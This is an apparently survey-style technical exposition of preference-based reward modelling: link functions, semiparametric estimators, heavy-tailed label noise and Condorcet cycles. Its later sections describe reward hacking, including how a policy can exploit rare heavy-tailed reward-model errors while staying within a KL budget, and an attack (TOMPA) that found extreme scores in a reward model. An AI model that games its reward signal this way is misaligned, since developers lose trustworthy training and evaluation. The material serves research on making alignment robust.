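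π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r(x, y) − λ(x))/β*)

The number β* depends on the budget, and λ(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β* · log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ(x)

Subtracting the rewards of two responses removes λ(x). If G is the unknown curve that turns reward differences into probabilities, then

P(y₁ beats y₀) = G(β* · t*), where t* = log[π*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − log[π*(y₀)/π₀(y₀)]

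Multiplying t* by β* only stretches or compresses the curve, which is unknown, so we can write Ψ(t) = G(β*t). If the network can represent the best policy, the labels follow a single-index model whose index comes from the language model's probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same index but sets Ψ to the logistic curve. Kallus proves the result for a family of divergences that includes KL.

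Training without a fixed link function leaves the scale of the scores undetermined, so the developer sets it afterwards. The rescaled policy is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 − 1/β) · π(y)^(1/β). Without using any labels, the developer adjusts β until the average divergence on a sample of prompts equals κ.

For the three drafts, holding the divergence fixed removes most of the harm from the wrong curve. With equal starting probabilities and κ = 0.2, the true scores lead to probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%. The Bradley–Terry scores lead to 64%, 19% and 17%, and the average true reward falls only from 2.13 to 2.12. The loss may be larger with many prompts, because they share one limit on total divergence and distorted score gaps can allocate too much of it to the wrong prompts.

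### How equal yes shares identify the gaps

With only A, B and C, a free curve cannot correct the Bradley–Terry gaps. The true gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and the fitted gaps are 0.34, 3.31 and 3.64. Both sets put the three pairs in the same order, so a rising curve can pass through the observed shares with either set.

We can now add a draft D with a true score of 2. People prefer A to D, D to B and B to C 56% of the time in each case. On a strictly rising curve, equal shares mean equal score gaps. A's lead over B is the sum of two of these gaps, so it must be twice B's lead over C. The labels now determine the ratio of the two leads, even though the curve is unspecified.

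Kallus's identification argument is a general version of this. Suppose some other score explains the labels equally well, so that a rising function m converts its gaps to the true ones. Gaps add up along a chain of responses under both scores, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

Cubing the gaps, for example, would turn 1 + 1 = 2 into 1 + 1 = 8. If the gaps in the data vary finely enough, the only increasing functions that satisfy the equation multiply every gap by the same constant. The score is then known up to that constant and a shift for each prompt, and neither affects the policy once the developer has fixed its divergence.

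The argument needs at least three possible responses per prompt. Typical datasets have only two labelled responses per prompt, so the chains must come from the network's generalization across prompts and from the assumption that the same curve applies everywhere.

### Profiling the curve

Kallus's first learner, profiled semiparametric preference optimization (PSPO), follows Cosslett. For a given policy, it works as follows:

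1. Compute t for every comparison.
2. Sort the comparisons by t.
3. Pool neighbouring answers wherever the yes share falls, as in the Turnbull estimator but with the direction reversed.
4. Compute the likelihood under the pooled curve.

PSPO then looks for the policy with the highest likelihood. Suppose that, in one policy's ordering of five comparisons, the answers are no, yes, no, yes, yes. Pooling gives yes probabilities of 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1, and a log-likelihood of 2 log ½, or −1.39. A policy that swaps the second and third comparisons fits perfectly, with a log-likelihood of zero.

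The likelihood here depends only on the order of the comparisons. A small change in the network usually doesn't change that order, so the likelihood stays the same and its gradient is zero. When two comparisons swap places, the likelihood can jump. Gradient-based training can't work directly on this likelihood, so Kallus fits the curve by pooling, interpolates between its steps, trains the network for a while with the curve fixed, and then repeats the process.

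### Averaging nearby answers

Orthogonalized semiparametric preference optimization (OSPO) replaces pooling with a local average, much like Klein and Spady's:

ĝ(u) = Σⱼ K((tⱼ − u)/b) · zⱼ / Σⱼ K((tⱼ − u)/b)

Here zⱼ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, K gives more weight to comparisons whose index is close to u, and the bandwidth b sets how close they must be. The bandwidth scales with the spread of the indices, so doubling all the scores has no effect. When OSPO predicts a comparison, it leaves that comparison's answer out of the average.

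Kallus does not force this curve to rise. It rises at the true score, apart from sampling error, but it need not rise at a wrong score, even with unlimited data. Suppose a policy scores responses only by length. When one response is 50 words longer, the extra words often add a useful fact, and 70% of people prefer it. When it is 500 words longer, much of the extra text is padding, and only 40% prefer it. The share of yes answers falls as the difference in length grows, although it still rises with the true score. This can happen because the estimated curve averages Ψ over all pairs with the same wrong score, and the true gaps in those pairs can grow or shrink as the wrong score rises.

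In a survey with known prices, a dip in the curve suggests sampling error or flawed questions, but here it may just mean that the network hasn't learned the right score yet.

Leaving the curve unconstrained also makes OSPO less sensitive to errors in it. For any given score, the curve that maximises the expected likelihood is the true average answer at each value of t. Near that maximum, a small error of size ε in the curve changes the expected likelihood by an amount of order ε², so an error of 0.05 changes it by something on the order of 0.0025. The method is orthogonal in this sense. If the curve were forced to rise, then at a wrong score it would generally be away from the maximum, where errors have a larger effect.

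OSPO can't distinguish a score from its negative. Changing the sign of every score and flipping the curve to match gives the same likelihood, but the resulting policy favours the worst responses. After training, the developer checks whether higher scores go with more yes answers, and changes the sign of the scores if they don't.

### Ranking pairs of pairs

Ranking semiparametric preference optimization (RSPO) uses only the order of the indices, so it doesn't need to estimate the link function. It pairs a comparison answered yes with one answered no and checks whether the yes comparison has the higher index. The objective is the share of such pairs that the policy orders correctly. Aaron Han proposed this approach for linear scores in 1987, and Robert Sherman later proved that its error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2).

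Let sᵢ be the winner's implied score minus the loser's in comparison i. If the curve is symmetric, so that reversing a pair turns a probability p into 1 − p, then comparisons i and j are in the right order when sᵢ + sⱼ is positive.

Suppose the policy gives three comparisons winning margins of 3, 2 and −1. The negative margin is an upset, in which the annotator chose the lower-scoring response. Adding it to either of the other margins gives a positive sum, so RSPO treats it as the kind of upset that happens between similar responses. If the margin were −4 instead, both sums would be negative. Maximum score would count one error in either case.

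For training, Kallus replaces the yes/no check with a smooth loss:

Σᵢⱼ log(1 + exp(−sᵢ − sⱼ))

This is DPO's loss with the sum of two margins in place of one, so Kallus calls it pairs-of-pairs DPO. It is easy to add to existing software, but it uses the logistic function again. Kallus warns that his theorem for RSPO, which covers the exact ranking objective, doesn't apply directly to this version.

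### What the guarantees require

All three learners converge on the best policy as the number of labels grows, under somewhat different conditions. The policy class must contain the best policy, and the labelled pairs must cover the responses the original model would generate. For OSPO and RSPO, any score that fits the true gaps closely through some curve must also fit them closely through a straight line. This requirement strengthens the identification condition enough to give a convergence rate.

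Their proofs also require Ψ to have a positive slope throughout the relevant range. The curve in the position-bias example meets this condition, but its slope at zero is 0.01 per point, compared with 1 without the bias, so labels on similar drafts would carry almost no information about which is better.

PSPO's guarantee does not include a convergence rate. For OSPO and RSPO, the error is of order √(log n/n) when the class of policies is simple, which is almost as fast as for logistic regression. For richer classes, the two methods' rates can differ greatly. In one of Kallus's examples, they are about n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving the bound would take 16 times as many labels with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO. These are upper bounds, so RSPO may do much better in practice.

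If the network cannot represent the best policy, the theorems no longer apply. Each learner would then find the closest fit under its own objective, and the three fits could differ.

### Tests with simulated annotators

In his first experiment, Kallus used the same curve as in the position-bias example and varied the shift from 0, where the curve is exactly logistic, to 1.5. Each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers with ten possible responses, and the policies were small neural networks. He trained every method on 1,000 comparisons, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the average true rewards at a KL divergence of 0.2.

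All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. DPO's reward fell as the shift grew. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was robust to small shifts but also lost reward at larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. PSPO's reward was lower than that of the best methods but stayed nearly constant, and OSPO had the highest reward throughout.

OSPO's lead at a shift of zero is surprising, because DPO used the correct curve there and OSPO had to estimate it. Large-sample theory gives no reason to expect better results from estimating the curve in that case, so the lead probably comes from how the networks trained on 1,000 labels. PSPO and OSPO also started from a short DPO run, so neither result shows how they would perform without initial training under the logistic model.

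In the second experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Kallus took the "true" rewards from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and simulated the labels from the reward differences, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. He compared the trained models at a KL divergence of 0.5.

The methods performed similarly under the logistic curve, and DPO again got worse as the shift grew. This time pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable alternative. PSPO and OSPO were noisy and needed extra measures to train, including mixing in 5% of the logistic curve to avoid flat regions.

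This is weak evidence about language models. The default run used only 400 comparisons, four at each of 100 steps. Kallus repeated each setting four times and evaluated each policy on 64 prompts drawn from the same set as the training data. He says the results should be read qualitatively.

The curves were also closer to logistic than in the first experiment, because the noise had a slope of 1 instead of 4. At a shift of 1.5, a gap of 1 gives a yes share of 65% and a gap of 2 gives 80%. A logistic curve with a smaller slope that also gives 65% at a gap of 1 would give 78% at a gap of 2. Part of DPO's decline may therefore be due to noisier labels, although the other methods had the same labels and declined less.

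### Learning from the winner alone

Zhang and Ying (2025) proposed an algorithm that needs neither a known curve nor a fitted score. It improves a policy by asking whether a small random change made it better. *Sign-SZPO*, a later version of their paper, gives these steps for each round:

1. Draw a random direction v and shift all the policy's weights slightly in that direction.
2. Generate N pairs of batches, each with D outputs from the old policy and D from the shifted one.
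3. Ask an annotator which batch in each pair is better.
4. If the shifted policy wins the majority, move the weights along v. Otherwise, move them the opposite way.

For a small shift along v, the change in average reward is proportional to the inner product of v and the direction of steepest improvement. The change is positive when v points toward higher reward, and with any symmetric, increasing link function, a positive difference between batches produces a majority of yes answers.

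A policy can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose the shifted policy gives a response one point better than the original policy's on 60% of prompts and ten points worse on the other 40%. Its average reward is 3.4 points lower, but if annotators compare one response from each policy and nearly always pick the better one, the shifted policy gets about 60% of the votes. Comparing larger batches of responses solves this, because a batch's average quality is close to the policy's average. Zhang and Ying show that the smallest difference the votes can reliably detect shrinks like 1/√D, where D is the batch size. They acknowledge that people may not judge large batches accurately.

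They measure progress by the size of the reward's gradient, which is zero when no small change to the policy would help. Up to logarithms, their bound is

√d · [√(H/T) + 1/(√G′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D]

where d is the number of weights, T the number of rounds, H the length of a task, G′(0) the slope of the unknown curve at zero, and ε_D the smallest detectable difference. With a billion weights, √d is about 32,000. Each round also needs new labels on new outputs, so the method cannot learn from an existing dataset. Zhang and Ying's experiments used standard reinforcement learning tasks and simulated annotators, some with a linear link. Sign-SZPO compared favourably with methods that assumed Bradley–Terry, but they describe these tests as a proof of concept.

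*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing dataset and a much simpler rule. It gives every step of the chosen output a reward of +1 and every step of the rejected output a reward of −1, then passes these rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They prove that these labels fit the preferences best for any increasing link function, provided that rewards are restricted to between −1 and 1 and no step appears twice in the data. As with the unanimous pairs in the section on logistic models, nothing in the data limits the gaps between rewards, so the best fit makes them as large as the bounds allow.

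The rule doesn't depend on the link function because it doesn't measure how much better one response is than the other. A narrow win and an overwhelming one receive the same labels. If the same response appears several times, its effective reward is the average of its labels, so three wins and one loss give 0.5. That average does depend on the link function and the opponents, and Xu and colleagues note that it is no longer the best fit.

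On D4RL, a standard set of simulated control tasks, the rule often did about as well as training on the true rewards, and it beat other preference-based methods in most cases. ±1 labels can therefore be enough to train a good policy, but they are not estimates of a reward scale.

### What the free curve costs

Bradley–Terry measures reward in units of annotator noise, so a gap of 2 between two responses has a fixed meaning. When the link function is free, the gap has no meaning until the developer chooses a scale. The scale doesn't affect which of several responses scores highest, but it changes the effect of a fixed divergence penalty β in reinforcement learning, so the developer needs to set a limit on the divergence instead. A margin of error in reward points also depends on the scale, but the fitted link function can convert it to a range of probabilities.

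If the logistic curve is right, leaving it free also loses some information. Changing the curve can have the same effect as certain changes in the weights, such as doubling all of them, so the labels no longer help to estimate those changes. Where the share of yes answers is close to 0 or 1, there are few labels, and the estimated curve may give little information about how far apart two scores are.

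In practice, PSPO and OSPO are also harder to train than DPO, which has a smooth loss for each comparison. PSPO's loss has flat regions and jumps, and OSPO must store past comparisons to compute its local averages. Pairs-of-pairs DPO avoids both problems but protects less against a wrong link function. A developer with a large language model would probably try it first because it differs so little from DPO.

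### One score and one source of noise

Leaving the link function free doesn't help when no single score fits the judgements, as with the three drafts in the previous section, where A's majority over C was the smallest of the three majorities.

The noise must also depend only on the score difference. In the earlier example, hurried annotators choose the better response less often than careful ones. If each pair goes to a random annotator, the shares of yes answers average out to one curve, which a free link can learn. But if careful annotators judge the short responses and hurried ones judge the long responses, the same score difference produces two different shares of yes answers. Because the model has only one curve, it will underestimate the differences in quality between long responses.

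Maximum score works here because the better response still wins a majority in both groups. But Kallus points out that with flexible scores, the developer can learn only which response is better from majorities, because many different sets of score gaps fit the same winners. The developer needs the common curve to learn the size of the gaps.

Because of that dependence, Whitfill and Slocum's objection to inferring importance from frequency applies here too. Under any strictly increasing link function, two pairs with the same share of yes answers have the same score gap, however different their stakes, and more labels would not separate them.

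## Heavy tails in judgements and in reward errors

When 99% of people prefer one response to another, the score gap this implies depends on the tail of the link function. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. In reward modelling, the term can describe either the noise in human choices, which varies between people judging the same pair, or the error of the fitted reward model, which varies between responses. Annotators' choices might follow a logistic curve exactly while the network gives an enormous score to a strange string of characters that no annotator has seen. Both differ from the fat tail of a price survey, where many people still accept the highest price.

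### The link's tail and large gaps

Suppose 75% of people prefer draft A to draft B and 99% prefer A to draft C. The table shows how the reward gap between A and the other draft grows with the percentage of people who prefer A, under three link functions, with the gap at 75% set to 1. The Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(Δ)/π, where Δ is the reward gap, comes from very heavy-tailed noise.

| Yes share | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
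|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 32 |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 6.3 | 318 |

A moderate gap is enough to produce a 99% majority under normal noise, but Cauchy noise requires a huge gap because it is much more often large enough to reverse a wide one.

A chain of comparisons can show which column is right, but labels on these two pairs can't. Suppose there are five drafts and 75% of people prefer each one to the next. If one set of scores fits all the comparisons, the first draft should beat the fifth 99.7% of the time under the normal curve, 98.8% under the logistic and 92.2% under the Cauchy. A hundred labels on that pair would usually be enough to tell the Cauchy curve from the other two, but telling the normal from the logistic would take about a thousand.

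Even if the logistic curve is correct, large gaps are hard to estimate. A small change in the yes share p changes the estimated gap by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This factor is 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.99. Lowering the share from 99% to 98% reduces the estimated gap from 4.6 to 3.9, and a unanimous yes makes it infinite. With β = 0.5 in the reinforcement learning objective, the difference between 4.6 and 3.9 changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of four.

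### Labels flipped by accident

Accidental clicks put a ceiling on the yes share, like the random clicks in the first section. If 2% of labels flip, a true yes share of p becomes

0.98p + 0.02(1 − p)

This never exceeds 98%, so apart from sampling error, a logistic fit to the pair can't give a gap above ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9.

| True gap | True yes share | Share after flips | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
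| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 93.4% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 97.996% | 3.9 |

The flips barely affect close pairs, but they remove almost all the difference between a gap of 6 and a gap of 10.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early attempt to allow for such errors. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers followed the logistic model 90% of the time and otherwise answered at random. Half of the random answers match the intended one by chance, so this is equivalent to flipping 5% of answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain the 10% figure, and estimates the share of random answers from the data instead.

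This correction gives a robust loss, meaning one that a few wrong labels cannot distort much. With a flip rate of ε, the loss for one comparison is

−log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)]

where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Suppose the model scores the chosen response 6 points below the rejected one. The ordinary logistic loss pushes the gap with a strength of 0.998, but with ε = 0.02 the robust loss pushes with a strength of only 0.11. As with KTO's loss, the model may also ignore correct labels that contradict it.

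The robust loss also depends on a good estimate of ε. If 97% of people prefer A and no labels flipped, the gap is 3.5, but a developer who assumes a 2% flip rate would estimate 4.6. The developer could measure the rate by mixing in pairs where one response is plainly broken. Twenty wrong answers in a thousand would give an estimate of 2% with a standard error of 0.4 points. But annotators may slip more or less often on ordinary pairs, and some of the wrong answers may be real judgements. Under a Cauchy link, 2% of answers would be wrong even with no flips if the gap were 16 times the gap that gives a 75% yes share.

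Robust training can leave the link function unchanged. *RE-PO* (2025), a robust training framework, obtains preference probabilities by applying the logistic function to the difference between the losses for the two possible labels. With DPO's loss, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula, so the logistic tail remains.

### Strong preferences and unseen pairs

Errors at extreme probabilities can spread to pairs that nobody has compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) analyse this for three options in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Suppose 99% of people prefer A to C and 98% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model then gives odds of 99/49 that A is preferred to B, or a probability of 67%.

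Suppose two training runs learn slightly different values for A against C. The run that learns 98.01% predicts that A beats B 50% of the time, while the run that learns 99.99% predicts 99.5%. (The paper gives 96% for the second case, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The prediction depends on the small difference between A's and B's large leads over C.

Xu and Kankanhalli show that this sensitivity has no upper limit under the logistic curve or other smooth, symmetric link functions. For Bradley–Terry, they calculate that if every combination of the two known probabilities were equally likely, a small change in one would change the third by more than twice as much in 7% of cases, and by more than ten times as much in 0.3%. Real datasets could have more or fewer such cases, depending on how many one-sided pairs they contain.

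To test the effect in a language model, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training comparisons, and the second beat the third at a rate that varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preferences sometimes moved from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the data. But some jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. The experiment supports the claim that small changes in data can have large effects, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause.

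Xu and Kankanhalli suggest collecting rankings of three or more options, because they prove that the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive than the probability of a pair. Collecting rankings doesn't by itself make predictions about pairs more robust, because their ranking model gives the same probability for A against B as Bradley–Terry does when the scores are the same. Rankings would help if they provided more evidence about those scores.

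### How rare errors get past a KL penalty

The second kind of heavy tail is in the reward model's errors. The fitted reward is U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. Developers use the KL penalty partly to keep the language model close to responses on which X is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail completely when X is heavy-tailed.

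The following construction shows how the failure works:

1. Pick a high level t. Let q be the original model's probability of giving a response whose error is above t.
2. Build a new policy that draws from this group of responses with probability δ and otherwise answers as the original model would.
3. Drawing only from the group would have a KL divergence of ln(1/q). Since the new policy does so only a share δ of the time, its divergence is at most δ ln(1/q).
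4. Each response from the group has an error above t, so for large t the average error rises by about δt or more.

A divergence budget of 0.1 therefore allows δ = 0.1/ln(1/q) and a gain of about 0.1 · t/ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the gain grows without bound as t increases. The table compares a Pareto tail with exponent 2 (q = 1/t²) with a unit exponential tail (q = e^(−t)).

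| Level t | Pareto: share moved | Pareto: gain | Exponential: share moved | Exponential: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.2 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.72% | 7 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.36% | 3,600 | 0.00001% | 0.1 |

With the exponential tail, no policy within the budget can raise the average error by more than 0.52. Changing fewer than four responses in a thousand is enough to raise it by 3,600 with the Pareto tail. The other responses are as good as before, so the average true value hardly changes unless true values have extreme tails too.

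A smaller budget does not prevent this, because a gain of 7 uses a budget of 0.1 at t = 1,000 but only 0.0002 at t = 1,000,000. The usual penalty β has the same weakness. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the weights in the exponential formula for the best policy add up to infinity, so the formula no longer works.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because a policy learns from the responses it samples. Ten million samples from the original model would include a one-in-a-million response about ten times, but almost certainly not a one-in-a-trillion response. Language models also have a limited response length, so there are finitely many responses and a largest error. This means the error distribution is not strictly heavy-tailed, but the construction still works up to that largest error.

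Selecting high-scoring responses has a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, responses above a very high score threshold are no better on average than the original model's, since almost all of them pass the threshold because of their errors.

### Light tails and dependent errors

Thinner tails can make optimisation safe. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and normal with variance 1. A KL budget of 0.1 then raises the fitted reward by 0.63, of which 0.32 is true value and the rest is error. With a larger budget, true value still makes up half of the increase.

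Kwa and colleagues state a general version of this result, in which the true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. They assume that V and X are independent and light-tailed, but their definition includes the exponential distribution, for which the result fails. With a unit exponential error and β below 1, a policy can raise the objective without limit through error alone. For the result to hold, the error's tail must be thinner than any exponential tail, as the normal distribution's is.

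Independence is also a strong assumption. A flattering response may get a high score because it flatters, and be worse for the same reason. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normal values and errors that may be correlated. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, then among responses with a fitted reward above a high level m, the average true value is about

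m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and no correlation, the average is m/2. The paper assumes that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive average. If the errors vary more than the true values, the average can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −m/4, so selecting for higher scores makes the responses worse even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between the errors and the true values explains why true quality fell under strong optimisation in the 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues.

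When heavy-tailed errors depend on the true value, a thinner tail can also make the average true value fall faster than a heavier one, reversing the usual ranking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure merely becomes useless or does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi then constructed a case in which the largest errors occur on the responses with the lowest true value. As the threshold m rises, the average true value falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to m^(−(b − 1)), where a larger b now means a thinner error tail. Raising m tenfold therefore divides the average by about 100 at b = 3 and by about 10,000 at b = 5.

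### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, whose distribution was ambiguous.

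The researchers then searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The sequence was therefore not useful for the construction above.

These results are reassuring only for those two models and that search. Light-tailed fitted rewards suggest that the errors are light-tailed too but do not prove it, because the researchers did not observe true values. A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about responses rarer than about one in 5,000, and the gain of 7 in the table depends on responses that occur once in a million. Reward models and methods for attacking them have both changed since 2024.

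*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent example, in which an attack called TOMPA trained a small language model against a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The attack passes token numbers directly to the reward model and leaves out the user's prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal, and a second reward model's scores first rose and then fell. The result shows that training can find extreme scores in a recent reward model, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training because the input was unusual.

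### Replacing the KL divergence

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] · log Σ π(y)^α · π₀(y)^(1 − α)

The order α is greater than 1, and the formula approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders give much more weight to responses whose probability has increased by a large factor. With α = 3 and a budget of 0.1, the construction above would raise the average Pareto error by about 0.06 at t = 1,000 and 0.006 at t = 1,000,000, compared with 7 and 3,600 under KL.

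The best policy also changes. Under KL, its weights grow exponentially with the reward. Under a Rényi limit they are proportional to

π₀(y) · max(r(x, y) − c, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where the budget determines the threshold c. Suppose two responses start out equally probable, and their rewards are 10 and 20 points above c. With α = 2, the better one becomes twice as probable as the other. With a KL penalty and β = 1, it becomes about 22,000 times as probable.

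The main guarantee assumes that the chance of a centred reward beyond s is at most 2exp(−(s/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This includes heavy tails when θ is below 1, but it excludes Pareto tails. If the rewards have scale C, their average can then rise by at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α + k]^(1/θ) + 2)

where k is a positive constant that depends on α and θ. The bound is finite but loose, since it allows a gain of more than 2C even when the two policies are identical.

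Pareto errors need a separate argument. The formula for the best policy requires only that the average of |r|^(α/(α − 1)) is finite. For a Pareto tail with exponent 2, this average is infinite at α = 2 but finite at α = 3. At α = 3, Hölder's inequality shows that no policy within a Rényi budget of 0.1 can raise the average error from 2 to more than 2.7. Both bounds limit only how far the reward or its error can rise, so neither guarantees that true quality improves.

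Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. They measured quality with a second, stronger reward model. When the training reward was heavy-tailed, measured quality under KL rose and then collapsed. With orders from 2 to 10, it was much more stable and typically levelled off.

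The comparison used a penalty weight of 1 for every order. Because the Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, a higher order also meant a stronger penalty. Some of the improvement at higher orders might therefore have come from staying closer to the original model. Tuning the penalty weight separately for each order would help to settle this.

Choosing the best of n samples already limits any response's increase in probability to a factor of n. With n = 16, a one-in-a-million response has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being chosen. But this does not remove heavy-tailed errors. If the true values were all equal and the errors had the Pareto tail, the best of 16 would have an average error of 7.1, compared with 2 for a random response.

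### Bounded rewards

A developer can also limit the reward itself. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, moving a share δ of the probability can raise the average by at most δ. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

where y_ref is a response from the model before reinforcement learning. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new response beats the reference. The curve is steepest when the two are equally good, so training gets a strong signal at the start and a weaker one as the scores rise.

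They trained Gemma2-2B on the UltraFeedback dataset and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare its responses after reinforcement learning with those from before. The table gives some of the win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for response length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to a band around the running mean | 0.0% |
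| Rescaled with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the lead over the reference | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because the band moves up as the average reward rises, so it sets no lasting ceiling. In another run, a fixed ceiling reduced the problem. Raising the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced it, which suggests that the reward errors in this experiment were not the kind that makes a KL penalty useless.

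Bounded rewards also help PPO, the training algorithm in the table, for a reason unrelated to errors in the reward model. PPO uses a second network to predict future rewards, and large rewards make its predictions unstable. Bounding rewards helped less with an algorithm that has no such network. The experiment therefore supports bounded rewards in practice, but it does not isolate their effect on heavy-tailed errors.

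The limit must apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not help, because a few extreme errors can still raise the average to where the function is nearly flat. The policy can then reach almost the maximum reward while staying close to the original model and improving very little.

Bounding each response's reward removes most of the difference in reward between extreme responses. Leads of 0, 4 and 8 points over the reference become rewards of 0.5, 0.982 and 0.9997. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy makes the second response 124 times as probable as the first, but the third only 1.2 times as probable as the second. At the other end, a poor answer and a dangerous one both get a reward close to zero.

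Clipping rewards is acceptable if the extreme scores are mostly errors, but harmful if they are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the rewards, training does not teach the program to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

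## What a fitted score means when people disagree or preferences form cycles

When majority preferences form a cycle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle, no set of scores can agree with all of them. Suppose 100 people compare each pair of three drafts, and 70 prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 70 prefer C to A. Scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C, which contradicts the third majority.

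The Bradley–Terry model gives the three drafts the same score, because each wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, and it therefore predicts 50% for every pair. The KL divergence between the observed and fitted shares is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082

This loss is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is small for one comparison, but over all 300 the observed counts are about 50 billion times as probable under the raw shares as under the fitted ones. The fitted scores would be the same if everyone had been indifferent.

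A cycle can arise even if every person is consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, in which a third of the population ranks the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If everyone is consistent, the three majorities can't all exceed two-thirds, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of them. If all three true shares are 70% and the same population judges every pair, at least one person in ten must have cyclic preferences themselves.

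### When one score per response is enough

Pukdee and colleagues start from the dataset instead of assuming that scores exist. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a random entry has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The preference that the data contain for a pair is

ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

ω is the conditional preference distribution. If A beats B in 7% of entries and B beats A in 3%, then ω for A over B is 7/(7 + 3), or 70%. ω is undefined for a pair that nobody has compared.

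The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce ω exactly if, and only if, each response has a positive number h(x, y) such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The score is then ln h. If we go round a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the h's cancel, so the three ratios of wins to losses must multiply to 1. In the cycle each ratio is 7/3, so the product is 12.7. The condition can also fail without a cycle. In the earlier table, where 80% preferred A to B, 80% preferred B to C and 70% preferred A to C, the product is 4 × 4 × 3/7, or 6.9.

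One way to guarantee the condition is to draw winners and losers independently. Suppose a developer takes every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model, without asking annotators. The fitted score is then

r(x, y) = ln[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write y. If the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the weak model with 10%, 30% and 60%, the scores are 1.79, 0 and −1.79. These scores measure how typical a response is of the strong model, which may include its habits as well as its quality.

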